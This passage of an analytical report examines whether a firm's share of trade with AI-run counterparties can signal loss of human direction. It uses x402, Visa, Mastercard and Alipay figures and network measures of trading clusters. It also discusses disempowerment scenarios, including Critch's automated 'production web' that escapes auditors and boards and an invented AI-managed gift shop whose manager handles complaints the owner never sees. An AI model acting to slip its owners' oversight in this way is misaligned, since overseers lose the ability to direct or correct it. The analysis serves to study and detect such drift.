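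Coinbase, which handled 64% of settlements on Base, began charging a fee per settlement on 1 January 2026. Daily payments then had their largest sustained fall of the period studied. The fall is consistent with much of the traffic having existed only because settlement was free, but some large operators were winding down in the same weeks, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the number of active paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 14,581, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. A payment method that was growing in popularity would normally gain customers.

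Counting sellers doesn't help measure this trade either. The Coinbase catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they used only 811 receiving addresses. Two of those addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had together earned about $2,234. When the researchers contacted each of the 910 websites behind the listings, 52% still responded with a request for payment.

x402 does appear to have some real customers. Levine describes companies that charge a cent to copy the text of a web page, and sales teams whose agents pay a few cents to look up a potential client. He apparently bought the data for his article this way, for 47 cents. But a purchase like his is hard to find among millions of payments that cost nothing to make.

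### What the card networks have disclosed

The card networks carry far more trade than x402, and they have published much less about agents. On Visa's earnings call of 27 October 2026, its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said agent purchases would remain very small next to the rest of the business through the coming financial year. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year and didn't disclose how many came from agents. That article and PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) both report that Visa said it had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months. This figure counts the companies that could send agent purchases and doesn't measure how many purchases they send.

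Mastercard gave a similar account. On the company's third-quarter call, its chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the market was in its "early days", with volumes rising each week but not yet significant, according to The Paypers. About a month later, its head of investor relations, Devin Corr, told a UBS conference that agent purchases were still not material to the business. MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind* also reports Corr saying that every Agent Pay purchase uses a token. Mastercard should therefore be able to count these purchases exactly, but it has so far chosen not to publish the number.

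These statements deserve some weight because both companies are promoting agent payments, and their executives would have good reason to mention a large number to investors if they had one.

The only percentage comes second-hand from Mastercard. Hobart-Williams reports that in July the company cited research estimating that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number, and 0.2% by value. If these figures are right, the average purchase involving an agent is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. A shop with 1,000 online orders a month would receive four involving agents if those orders were spread evenly across shops, which they surely aren't. The estimate also includes purchases where an agent helped but the customer checked the basket and placed the order.

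### Alipay's hundreds of millions

The largest figures come from China. In February 2026, Ant Group's payment app, Alipay (2026), announced that its AI Pay service had handled more than 120 million transactions in a week. That is almost as many as Ling and colleagues found on Base in 280 days. In a press release of 26 May, Alipay (2026) claimed 300 million transactions to date and more than 100 million users.

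The two announcements together suggest that the week in February was exceptional. It accounts for 120 million of the 300 million payments, which leaves 180 million for all the other weeks since the service began in 2025. Even if all 180 million came between mid-February and late May, the average would be about 12 million a week, a tenth of the February figure. The record may be due more to a launch than to the acceleration in agent commerce that Alipay said it showed, because Alibaba's Qwen app had started taking food and drink orders through AI Pay only the month before. For comparison, Alipay's tap-to-pay service was handling over 100 million payments a day in January.

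Later reports are hard to reconcile. On 11 September, *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (李, 2026) reported Alipay's claim that the number of purchases people delegate to agents had grown sevenfold in five months. Five days later, *支付宝 AI 支付获全球支付创新大奖* (财经网, 2026), a news item about an industry award, still gave AI Pay's total as 300 million. The item may have repeated the figure from May, or delegated purchases may be too small a part of AI Pay for their growth to change the total much. All of these numbers are Alipay's own, and no outside researcher can check them the way Ling and colleagues checked x402.

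Most of these payments also seem to involve a person at the moment of purchase. A Qwen user types that they want a coffee, and the app finds one and pays. Someone wearing smart glasses asks to pay and confirms. On the ladder of counterparties, these belong with the agent that buys what a person asked for, and many wouldn't count as dealings with an automated counterparty because the customer approved the deal. According to 李, Alipay's system pays without asking again when a purchase fits what the user authorised, and asks for confirmation when that is unclear. In September Alipay also introduced features closer to real delegation, including an agent that buys an item once its price falls below a target. The relevant figure here is how many payments go through without a confirmation, which Alipay hasn't published.

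Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, said at the same conference in Shanghai that agent commerce had reached its "ChatGPT moment" but that winning users' trust in it would take time. 聯合新聞網's *從KYC到「KYA」！AI支付進入場景落地比拼時期* (2026) reports the remark about trust and describes consumers as still cautious about letting AI handle payments directly.

### From a payment method to a firm

These figures are totals for a payment method or a network. None of the researchers or companies behind them has published what share of a single firm's trade is with AI-run counterparties.

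The x402 data come closest to showing how much a firm trades with AI-run counterparties, because every payment is recorded with the address that received it. A researcher could pick a seller in the catalogue, add up its x402 income, and remove payments from wallets linked to the seller. This would miss the seller's other income, and the companies Levine describes also take cards. Most sellers also have little x402 income to measure. Of the 811 receiving addresses in the catalogue, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had each taken in less than $4 in total.

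## Whether a high share shows that a firm has drifted

Suppose better records let an outsider see that 80% of a firm's trade was with automated counterparties, up from 30% three years earlier. Someone worried about drift might take this as a sign of it. The reasoning draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they can't operate without them. A state that depends on income taxes has a reason to keep its workers healthy, and a company needs staff who stay and customers who return. People can therefore influence an institution by withholding what they contribute, even if they have no vote in it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, connects its findings to the paper's scenario, in which people become less able to keep institutions aligned with human values as they become less central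 to them.

Applied to a single firm, the argument goes like this:

1. People who buy from a firm or sell to it act as a check on it. They complain, refuse deals, ask questions and notice oddities.
2. Automated partners do this less.
3. When automated partners replace people, the firm therefore loses part of an outside check.
4. A firm with weaker outside checks is more likely to drift.
5. So a rising counterparty share is evidence of drift.

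Even if every step of the argument holds, a high share mostly shows that a firm is at risk of drifting. A firm that lost its human customers last month may still be under full human direction today. The share would be better evidence that a firm has already drifted if drift also raised the share. That could happen if an AI that has taken over a firm's buying prefers suppliers whose software replies at once. This is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it.

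### What trading partners notice

Suppose the café's buying agent orders 400 sacks of flour instead of 40. A clerk at the mill thinks this is strange and phones the owner. If the owner has stopped reading the agent's log, the call may be the first she hears of the problem.

The closest thing to data on such warnings comes from research on fraud. Fraud is not drift, but it too can go on inside a firm without the owners seeing it. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people abusing their jobs to enrich themselves. Tips exposed 43% of the cases. Customers gave 21% of the tips and vendors 11%, so trading partners exposed roughly one case in seven, about as many as internal audit did.

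Employees gave 55% of the tips, so a firm that replaced its staff with AI would probably lose more warnings than one that replaced its human suppliers with AI-run ones. But replacing staff wouldn't change its share of trade with AI-run counterparties.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 230 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. No group dominated in revealing them. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, only 6%. Suppliers, clients and competitors also revealed some, typically after about 13 months, compared with 21 for employees and the SEC. The published version (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) concludes that detecting fraud "takes a village", because information about a firm is scattered and the people who happen to have it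 matter more than those with the most to gain from finding it. Commercial banks revealed none of the frauds, although they can see much of a firm's finances.

Both studies cover only frauds that came to light, so they can't show how often a supplier noticed something and said nothing. Suppliers often have reasons to keep quiet. The mill, for example, makes more money on 400 sacks than on 40. Some partners also take part in the fraud. In ACFE's study, 45% of cases involved corruption, which includes bribes and kickbacks. ACFE also lists being "unusually close" to a vendor or customer as a warning sign, and cases with that sign had a median loss of $300,000, against $104,000 for all cases. So a human partner is not always a check on a firm.

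### Whether software notices less

Experiments give some support to the claim that AI agents are less demanding partners. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents choosing among proposals from competing businesses accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task, and almost never the third. A seller in such a market does better by replying fast than by offering a good product. An agent that doesn't compare offers is also unlikely to leave a supplier that has become careless.

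*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar weakness when agents negotiated with each other. Buyer agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept as soon as the price fell within their budget. But some kept demanding cuts after the seller had stated its minimum price.

Training can change these habits. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a selling agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. In one example, the trained agent held out for its list price of $34.99 with three buyers at once, and pushed the keenest buyer from $10.45 to $32.50. It captured 84.7% of the gain available from the deal, while an untrained agent captured 1.5%. The paper attributes the untrained agent's result to language models' common tendency to close any deal. But training an agent to get a better price wouldn't teach it to question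 an unusual order, such as 400 sacks of flour for a café.

Many firms use ordinary software that compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice before paying. If the mill delivers 40 sacks and bills for 50, the program rejects the invoice every time, whereas a tired clerk may pay it. But if the café orders 400 sacks, receives 400 and is billed for 400, the documents agree and the program pays. Replacing clerks with such software improves the check on whether a deal went as agreed but removes the check on whether it made sense, which matters more to someone looking for drift.

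An automated partner also usually acts for a person, who may complain later. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong running shoes will return them. This check is slower than a refusal at the time of sale, and it weakens as people become less involved in each purchase. Someone who gives an agent a monthly budget may see only the total. If the customer is an AI-run firm, the person most closely involved may be an owner who looks at the profit once a quarter. The argument is therefore stronger for AI-run counterparties than for automated counterparties in general.

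Having a person involved doesn't guarantee a check either. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A clerk who approves every order her AI assistant recommends counts as a human counterparty, but she may check no more than the software would alone. The study also notes that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily a problem, since its advice may be good.

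### Owners, boards, courts and regulators

Suppliers and customers have much less power over a firm than its owners do. At Andon Market, for example, the lab behind the shop prompted the dismissal of the worker who was late. An owner can replace the software, a board can sell the business, a court can freeze its accounts and a regulator can close it. A firm could lose every human customer and still answer to its owners, board, courts and regulators.

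*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on an online forum, makes a similar point about the economy. It predicts that people will keep owning capital and have AI systems invest it for them. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI (AI that reliably acts in people's interests) could increase people's effective control. Suppose the café's owner lets an AI run everything, never checks it, and gets just the café she wanted. By the critique's reasoning she might have lost nothing, but the café has still drifted if she could no longer check or change what the AI does. The critique is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that drift is always harmful, and it leaves open whether the share can detect drift.

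David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership is enough to keep people in control. In an interview with Wiblin, he worries that people could become a "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand, though he concedes that this is one of the less certain parts of his account. The owner of a single firm could similarly keep the legal right to give orders but no longer know which orders to give.

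Formal controls also depend on information from outsiders. A court hears about the café's unpaid flour only if the mill sues. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, those with an explicit duty to look for wrongdoing, such as auditors and regulators, found only 35% of the frauds. Their share rose to slightly more than half after July 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and other reforms gave them stronger incentives. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 46.7% of frauds, against 16.3% in other industries. So if trading partners stopped complaining, lawmakers could compensate by strengthening other checks. A rising share of trade with AI-run counterparties is less worrying if they have done so.

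### Four firms

The table shows four invented firms, one for each combination of high or low share and drift or no drift.

| | People still direct the firm | The firm has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| High share | Six people run a company that sells data feeds, and all its customers are bots | An AI-run company resells computing time between programs, and its owner hasn't looked at it for a year |
| Low share | A baker phones the mill for flour and serves customers at the counter | An AI manages a gift shop with human suppliers and customers, and its owner has stopped reading the reports |

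An alarm based on the share would wrongly flag the data company. Its staff decide what to collect and what to charge, and they could shut down a feed at any time. Bots buy the data because it is meant for software. The same alarm would miss the gift shop because the shop trades with people.

The gift shop is the harder case for the argument because people outside the firm still check on it. Its customers complain and its suppliers ask questions, but the AI manager handles both. A complaint helps people direct a firm only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Andon Market is also AI-managed and has human customers and suppliers, and its trading record could be identical to the gift shop's. But its founders watch it closely, so it is the same kind of case as the baker.

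How often the alarm would be wrong depends on how many real firms resemble each example, and nobody knows that. If well-run firms like the data company are common, nearly all the alarms will be false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms. If most drifting firms resemble the gift shop, most of them won't set off the alarm.

### What would make the share more informative

Comparing a firm with similar firms removes much of the effect of its type of business. A data seller at 97% is unremarkable if its competitors are between 90% and 99%, but a gift shop at 40% is unusual if other gift shops are between 2% and 10%. The comparison can also cancel some measurement errors. If a bank estimates every gift shop's share from card records, it will miss similar parts of each shop's trade, so the gap between shops may be meaningful even if every estimate is too low. This doesn't hold if the unusual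 shop pays in a different way from the rest.

**Change over time** should also be set against the industry's trend:

excess rise = the firm's rise − the average rise among similar firms

Suppose a grocer's share rises from 20% to 50% while the average for grocers rises from 15% to 40%. The grocer's excess rise is 30 − 25 = 5 percentage points. If a florist's share rises from 5% to 30% while the average for florists rises from 4% to 6%, its excess rise is 23 points. The florist's share is lower than the grocer's, but its larger excess rise gives more reason to ask what happened.

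This method can't detect drift that a whole industry undergoes together, which is a serious limitation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario, without data on actual firms, in which firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, so their managers feel they have no choice but to follow. This is the kind of change that *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about, but if every grocer handed over its buying to AI in the same three years, each would show an excess rise near zero. An outsider therefore needs to watch the industry average as well as each firm's excess rise.

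Whether a firm has drifted depends more on which decisions it handed over than on how many. Two cafés each place 38 of their 40 monthly orders with automated suppliers, so both have a purchase share of 95%. At the first, the owner chose all six suppliers and software repeats the orders. At the second, software also chose the suppliers, agreed the prices and dropped the mill that the café had used for ten years, so the owner has given up much more control. A bank could see part of this difference, because the second café would keep paying new suppliers, but it would have to ask who chose them.

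**Whether the firm can still switch to human partners** directly tests its ability to change course. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing dependence in which only more AI can match the pace AI sets, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The distinction also helps at the much smaller scale of a café. An owner who could go back to phoning suppliers within a week has delegated a task, but if nobody at the café knows what flour it uses or whom to call, she has lost the ability to direct that part of the business.

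A lender could test this by asking a firm to place a week's orders without its buying software, and recording the delay and extra cost. An outage might provide the same evidence. The test suits purchases better than sales. The data company could never replace its bot customers with people, because no person wants to buy 2,000 wheat prices a day, but that wouldn't show who directs the company. For its sales, it would be better to ask whether staff could change the prices or withdraw a feed without help from the software.

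## How to recognise a dense trading cluster

A firm's counterparty share doesn't show whether its partners also trade with one another. Suppose two data companies each make 90% of their sales to AI-run firms. The first sells wheat prices to 1,000 AI-run cafés, which earn their money from human customers and never trade with each other. The second belongs to a group of ten AI-run firms that buy nearly everything from each other. Only the second company belongs to a group that might keep going without human customers. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to map who trades with whom across the whole group.

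### Five measures on six firms

The usual map shows each firm as a point, with an arrow from each payer to every firm it pays. Each arrow stands for all the payments from one firm to another in the period. The table below shows invented payments by six firms in one month, with payers in the rows and recipients in the columns.

| Payer | Data seller | Computing host | Research service | Translator | Café | Power company |
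|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data seller | | $250 | $50 | | | |
| Computing host | $50 | | $100 | | | |
| Research service | | $150 | | $100 | | $200 |
| Translator | $100 | | | | | |
| Café | $100 | | | | | |
| Power company | | | | | | |

The first four firms look like a cluster. Five measures describe different aspects of their trade.

Density is the number of arrows divided by the number there could be. Six firms could have 6 × 5 = 30 arrows and these have nine, so the density is 0.30. Among the first four firms it is 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Density doesn't account for the size of each trading relationship. It also falls as a network grows, because a firm in a large economy doesn't need proportionally more suppliers. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, model the US economy with 6.46 million firms. Each firm has about 50 suppliers on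 average, yet only about eight in every million possible arrows exist.

The internal trade share is the fraction of a group's trade, by value, that takes place between its members. The first four firms spend $1,000 in the month, $800 of it with each other, so their internal share of purchases is 80%. Their internal share of sales is $800 out of $900, or 89%. Comparing purchases with sales can also show whether the group depends on outsiders. The four firms pay the power company $200 and earn only $100 from the café, so they need savings or outside money to continue.

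Reciprocity is the fraction of arrows that have another arrow going back. The data seller and the computing host pay each other, as do the host and the research service. That makes four arrows out of nine, or 0.44. Reciprocity captures whether firms are each other's customers. Some of it arises by chance, since in a random network with a density of 0.30, three in ten arrows would have a return arrow. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, correct for this:

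corrected reciprocity = (reciprocity − density) ÷ (1 − density)

For the six firms, this gives (0.44 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70, or about 0.21. Zero means there is as much mutual trade as chance would produce, 1 means all trade is mutual, and a negative number means there is less mutual trade than chance would produce.

A loop is a set of firms each reachable from every other by following the arrows. The data seller pays the research service, which pays the translator, which pays the data seller, and together with the host they form a loop of four. The café is outside the loop because nobody pays it, and the power company is outside because it pays nobody. Money can circulate within a loop and return to where it started. Being in a loop is quite normal, though. *Visualizing a large-scale structure of production network by N-body simulation* (2009), a study of Japanese firms, reports that basically all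 industries are entangled with one another in the connected part of the network.

An analyst finds the densely linked core by choosing a minimum number of partners and repeatedly removing every firm with fewer, until no more firms drop out. With a minimum of two, the café and the power company drop out and the other four firms remain. With a minimum of three, the host and the translator also drop out, which leaves the last two firms with one partner each, so they drop out too. Each firm in the core has several partners inside it, but the method ignores the direction of payment. For example, 60 cafés that all buy from the same 60 wholesalers form a core in which every firm has 60 partners, even if no wholesaler ever pays a café.

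Small versions of that pattern are common in ordinary trade. *Functional structure in production networks* (2021) found an unusually large number of closed squares, such as two cafés that share the same two wholesalers, in trade links inferred from Dutch economic statistics. The study explains them by complementarity, meaning that firms trade with partners that have what they lack rather than with similar firms. Two cafés with the same suppliers therefore don't usually trade with each other.

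### Denser than what?

An internal trade share of 40% means little until the analyst knows what share to expect. Suppose AI-run firms make 5% of all sales in an economy. If every buyer chose sellers at random, in proportion to their sales, AI-run firms would supply 5% of one another's purchases. If they actually supply 40%, that is eight times the random rate.

Now suppose all these firms trade in data feeds, an industry where AI-run firms make 35% of sales. A buyer with no preference between AI-run and other sellers would buy 35% of its feeds from AI-run ones. The ratio of observed to expected trade is then 40 ÷ 35, or 1.14. The payments haven't changed, so nearly all of the apparent clustering came from comparing a data business with the whole economy.

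Most real groups would buy from several industries, so the expected share is an average of the AI-run firms' share of sales in each industry, weighted by the group's spending there. If the group spends half its money on data feeds and half in industries where AI-run firms make 2% of sales, the expected share is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 2% = 18.5%, and the ratio is 2.2.

The ratio can mislead at both extremes. In an industry where AI-run firms make 35% of sales, a group that bought everything from itself would score only 100 ÷ 35, or 2.9. A tiny group that makes 0.01% of all sales and supplies 0.08% of its own purchases would score 8, even though it buys almost everything from outsiders. An analyst can adapt the correction for reciprocity by replacing density with the expected share. The adapted score is (40 − 5) ÷ 95, or 37%, against the whole economy and (40 − 35) ÷ 65, or 8%, within data feeds.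 The analyst should still publish the observed and expected shares, because very different pairs of shares can give the same score.

Beating a random baseline is a weak test, since real networks rarely look random. Garlaschelli and Loffredo measured 133 networks, and all of them had either more or less reciprocity than chance would give. Trade between countries had the most, rising from 0.68 in 1948 to 0.95 in 2000, while shareholdings among companies on two US stock exchanges were slightly below zero. *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024) reports that a random model can't reproduce the reciprocity of real networks even if it gives each point its actual number of incoming and outgoing arrows.

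A better baseline is the trade that ordinary business would produce. Bhattathiripad and Veetil build one from public data. Their model first links firms, making a link more likely if both firms are large and if the buyer's industry spends a lot on the seller's industry in the national accounts. It then spreads each buyer's spending across its suppliers as evenly as it can while staying close to the known sizes of firms and industries. An analyst could mark the AI-run firms in such a network, add up their expected purchases from one another, and compare the total with payment records.

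The evidence for this baseline is encouraging but limited. When the two economists applied the method to Japan, it produced a spread in the number of customers per firm close to the real one, which other researchers have mapped in detail. That doesn't show that the model predicts which firms trade with each other. The US version also has only 24 industries. If AI-run firms make 35% of sales of data feeds but 3% of sales in the broad industry that contains them, the model would predict that they supply about 3% of one another's purchases there. If they actually supply 40%, the model would give a ratio of 13, when the true ratio is 1.14.

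### Ordinary reasons to cluster

Industry and location are among the ordinary causes of dense trading to rule out. Fujiwara and Aoyama (2008), in *Large-scale structure of a nation-wide production network*, studied about a million Japanese firms and more than four million links between suppliers and customers. The groups that traded most among themselves formed along industry and regional lines. If many AI-run shops opened in San Francisco, they would probably trade with one another more than expected by chance, as other shops in the city do.

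Firms with the same owner may trade with each other outside any market. A parent company's subsidiaries often bill one another for rent, staff and software. If Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco sold candles to its café in Stockholm, the records would show a deal between two AI-run firms, but the same people would own both. An analyst can check ownership records and treat firms with the same owner as one.

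A shared platform can also draw firms together, because agents that find sellers through the same catalogue will tend to buy from the firms it lists, whoever runs the agents. The platform itself can look like a trading partner. According to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), Coinbase handled 77 million x402 transactions on two blockchains in the last quarter of 2025. If an analyst drew an arrow to and from Coinbase for each transaction, thousands of wallets that had never dealt with each other would appear to belong to a single cluster.

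The most direct way to control for all these causes at once is to compare AI-run buyers with similar human-run buyers. Suppose AI-run data companies in one city and on one platform buy 40% of their supplies from AI-run sellers. If similar human-run companies there buy 38%, being AI-run explains almost none of the clustering. If they buy 10%, the gap still needs explaining, though its cause may be harmless. Dealers in some financial markets, for example, trade heavily with one another as part of their business.

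### The shape of the x402 network

Ling and colleagues applied measures of this kind to x402 payments on Base. Their map has 536,690 addresses but only 718,668 arrows, or about 1.3 per address. They left out facilitators to avoid the Coinbase problem. They then grouped the addresses by having each one repeatedly take the label that carries the most payments among its neighbours.

The procedure found separate stars, each with a hub that collects payments from its own fleet of wallets. The 20 largest stars account for 93% of payments, and the two largest, t54 and lnpay, for nearly half. The researchers had already classed much of this traffic as internal to linked groups.

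| Measure | What a marketplace of agents would show | What x402 on Base shows |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected reciprocity | Many agents that buy from each other | 0.025 |
| Loops | Money that passes through several sellers and comes back | Almost none; a fifth of payments end at addresses that never pay anyone |
| Customers shared between hubs | Sellers that compete for the same buyers | An average overlap of 0.0036 between the 40 largest hubs |
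| Densely linked core | The busiest traders at its centre | 94 addresses, none of them a hub of the largest operators |

The overlap is the number of payers two hubs share, divided by the number that pay at least one of them. If two hubs had 1,000 payers each, an overlap of 0.0036 would mean they shared about seven. At least half of the pairs shared none.

In a marketplace, an agent might buy wheat prices from one seller and weather data from another, then sell a harvest forecast to a third party. It would have several partners, and would both make and receive payments. Nearly all x402 payments instead go from a wallet to its own hub and no further. This pattern doesn't seem to be peculiar to Base, since 95% of paying wallets on the Solana blockchain sent at least 90% of their payments to a single recipient.

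The stars also show why an analyst needs more than one measure. In an idealised star, 337 wallets make all their payments to one hub. The internal trade share is 100%, which by itself would suggest a completely self-contained economy, but density is 0.3%, reciprocity is zero, there are no loops, and none of the 337 wallets has more than one partner.

Money can circulate even if the map shows no loops, because the map covers only x402 payments. It misses the ordinary transfers that returned lnpay's takings to the fleet's funder. Adding those transfers would complete a loop, but a loop of one group's money isn't evidence of trade.

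The core of 94 addresses comes closest to a real cluster, since each has at least 58 partners among the other 93. If every address only paid or only received, each side would need at least 58 addresses, or 116 in total, so some of the 94 must do both. But a core doesn't show who owns its members, and one owner could control all 94. The big hubs aren't in the core because their wallets rarely pay anyone else.

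Ling and colleagues caution that the shape alone doesn't show that payments are fake, since an honest billing network can look the same. Thousands of households pay an electricity company that buys nothing from them, and two companies that serve different towns share no customers. Low reciprocity is also common in trade between firms. *Commodity-specific triads in the Dutch inter-industry production network* (2023) examined Dutch industries one commodity at a time and found that only 5% of links ran both ways in the median case, so a reciprocity of 0.025 is unremarkable for business. The near-absence of shared customers is better evidence that agents aren't shopping around.

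A later data set gives some sign of a market with overlapping customers. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. They studied 813 buyers who went on to pay an established seller they hadn't used before. On average, each of these buyers was connected to 381 other sellers through buyers who had used the same seller. But the 813 came from a pool of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 of whom paid anyone in the following 30 days. The only payments the researchers removed were those from a wallet to itself, so some of the overlap could come from fleets.

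### False clusters and hidden ones

One owner with many accounts can create a perfect cluster for almost nothing. Suppose they open ten wallets and have each one pay one cent to each of the others. The map shows ten firms with a density of 1, reciprocity of 1, a loop that includes everyone, and an internal trade share of 100%. The 90 payments cost $1.53 in fees at the average of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues use, and the cents stay with the owner. If the analyst merges the ten wallets into one point, all of this trade disappears from the map.

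Ramji and colleagues make sellers' ratings harder to fake by weighting each of a seller's customers by how much that customer has spent at sellers the buyer asking for the rating already uses. Payments to these independent sellers cost a faker their full value. They estimate that pushing a fake seller to the top of the list for all 813 buyers would cost $8,259, compared with $358 under a rule that only counts shared customers. An analyst of clusters could likewise give little weight to wallets that have spent little outside their own group.

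Merging linked wallets can show that trading is much more concentrated than it first appears. On Base, the 112 busiest paying wallets made half of all payments, but after Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, three operators made half. Besides shared funding, a nearly even split of activity is a clue that addresses have a common operator. Nine of the addresses that submit payments for facilitators each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of the total, which looks like a single company spreading its work evenly.

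But merging too much can also create a false cluster. According to the Dutch study, if a firm in industry 1 supplies a firm in industry 2, and a different firm in industry 2 supplies a different firm in industry 1, the two industries appear to supply each other although no two firms do. An analyst who merged all the customers of one wallet provider would make the same mistake.

A platform that handles payments between firms can hide a cluster. Suppose 50 AI-run firms trade only with one another, but a platform collects every payment and passes it on to the seller. The payment records show each firm paying the platform and being paid by it, but no firm paying another, so the measured internal trade share of the 50 firms is zero when it should be 100%. Their payment records would look the same if they had traded only with human-run firms on the platform. Only the platform's internal log, which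 matches each buyer to a seller, could distinguish the two cases.

Shared wallets hide trade even more thoroughly. Ramji and colleagues note that if several agents use one address as a shared treasury, their histories are mixed. If two AI-run firms keep their money in the same wallet, one can pay the other by changing a figure in a private ledger, and the blockchain records nothing. Sharing seems to be fairly common. Jin and colleagues traced 746 registered agents that advertise tools for other software and found only 605 distinct wallets. Ramji and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own key, which would let an analyst separate them, but only if the owners cooperate.

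Incomplete records also hide clusters, and they affect some measures more than others. If the translator in the first example paid the data seller by bank transfer and the analyst saw only card payments, the translator would drop out of the loop, but the internal share of purchases would fall only from 80% to 78%. Records that list only a firm's main suppliers cause the same problem on a larger scale. In the economies that Bhattathiripad and Veetil reconstructed, 88% to 99% of the connections between firms two steps apart ran through links worth less than 1% of a buyer's spending. Discarding those small payments would remove most of the chains that make up loops, even though most of the spending would remain in the data.

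## What it would mean for an economy to decouple from human direction

Suppose an analyst had complete records and found a group of AI-run firms that bought nearly everything from one another. The firms have different owners, and none of the trade is fake. The group might still be far from decoupled, because firms can depend on people in three ways:

- People are buyers. Their purchases give the firms a reason to produce.
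- People are owners. They receive the firms' income and can spend or invest it.
- People are decision-makers. They can change what the firms do or close them down.

A firm can lose one of these and keep the others. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a speculative blog post, imagines an automated version of Uber that runs on cryptocurrency. Its buyers are human passengers, and the programmer who wrote it gets a small cut, much as an owner would. The program pays a bounty to anyone who supplies the computing power it needs. A government that banned the service could arrest the programmer, but the service would carry on because it has no office or executives. Passengers could all stop using it, but nobody could change how it works. Conversely, the data company's customers are all bots, but its staff still decide what it does.

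The three kinds of dependence also support each other. People can buy things mainly because firms pay them to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people could buy less unless they had other income, such as profits or public payments. Ownership would therefore matter more as wages fell.

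### Four accounts of a separate economy

The main example in Alexander's post is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a parent eventually buys one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. An investment fund run by an algorithm becomes its owner, and its only remaining customers are trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. Each replacement makes sense for profits, but if every company did the same, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories that serve nobody.

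The smallest version of this economy has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could expand together without any human customer.

Alexander doubts that anyone would create such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, so nobody had a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. It could still form by accident. Two pricing algorithms, for example, once pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also suspects that people will always be the "stockholders of last resort", because every chain of investment starts with someone's money. He still worries that an economy with many layers could gradually drift away from what people want. If there are a hundred layers of companies between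 a mine and a household, and each serves its customer's purposes only 99% faithfully, the mine serves the household's purposes only about 37% faithfully. This probably overstates the problem, because a supplier that makes the wrong thing loses the order and has a reason to correct itself. Alexander doesn't expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would arrive before anyone had built such an economy.

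*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "production web" of highly automated companies. Companies adopt AI management assistants because those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and those in materials, construction, property and utilities form a small economy by trading with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can eventually operate with no input from companies outside the web. They sell people many goods at very low prices. They also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors can no longer trace their payments. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the web is serving people or merely keeping them content. Much later, the web uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

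Critch tells the story three times, changing which jobs companies automate first and whether the banks keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He blames competitive pressure, which would push the economy in this direction whichever firm took each step. For the story to hold, something must stop the owners from taking the profits and spending them as they like. Perhaps each board tells its AI to consult it less often because rivals that consult less are quicker, and a board that slowed down alone would fall behind. This is plausible for decisions that take seconds, but it is harder to see why a board could never call a halt over several years, unless the company had by then lost the staff who could carry out the order.

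Kulveit and colleagues focus on how much economic influence people keep, and their account doesn't require firms to form a closed group. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable and even grow richer through shares or public payments, but their part in the economy shrinks. Nearly all activity might eventually go towards AI operations, such as building vast computing facilities. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop producing goods that take a lot of resources, though entertainment could be nearly free.

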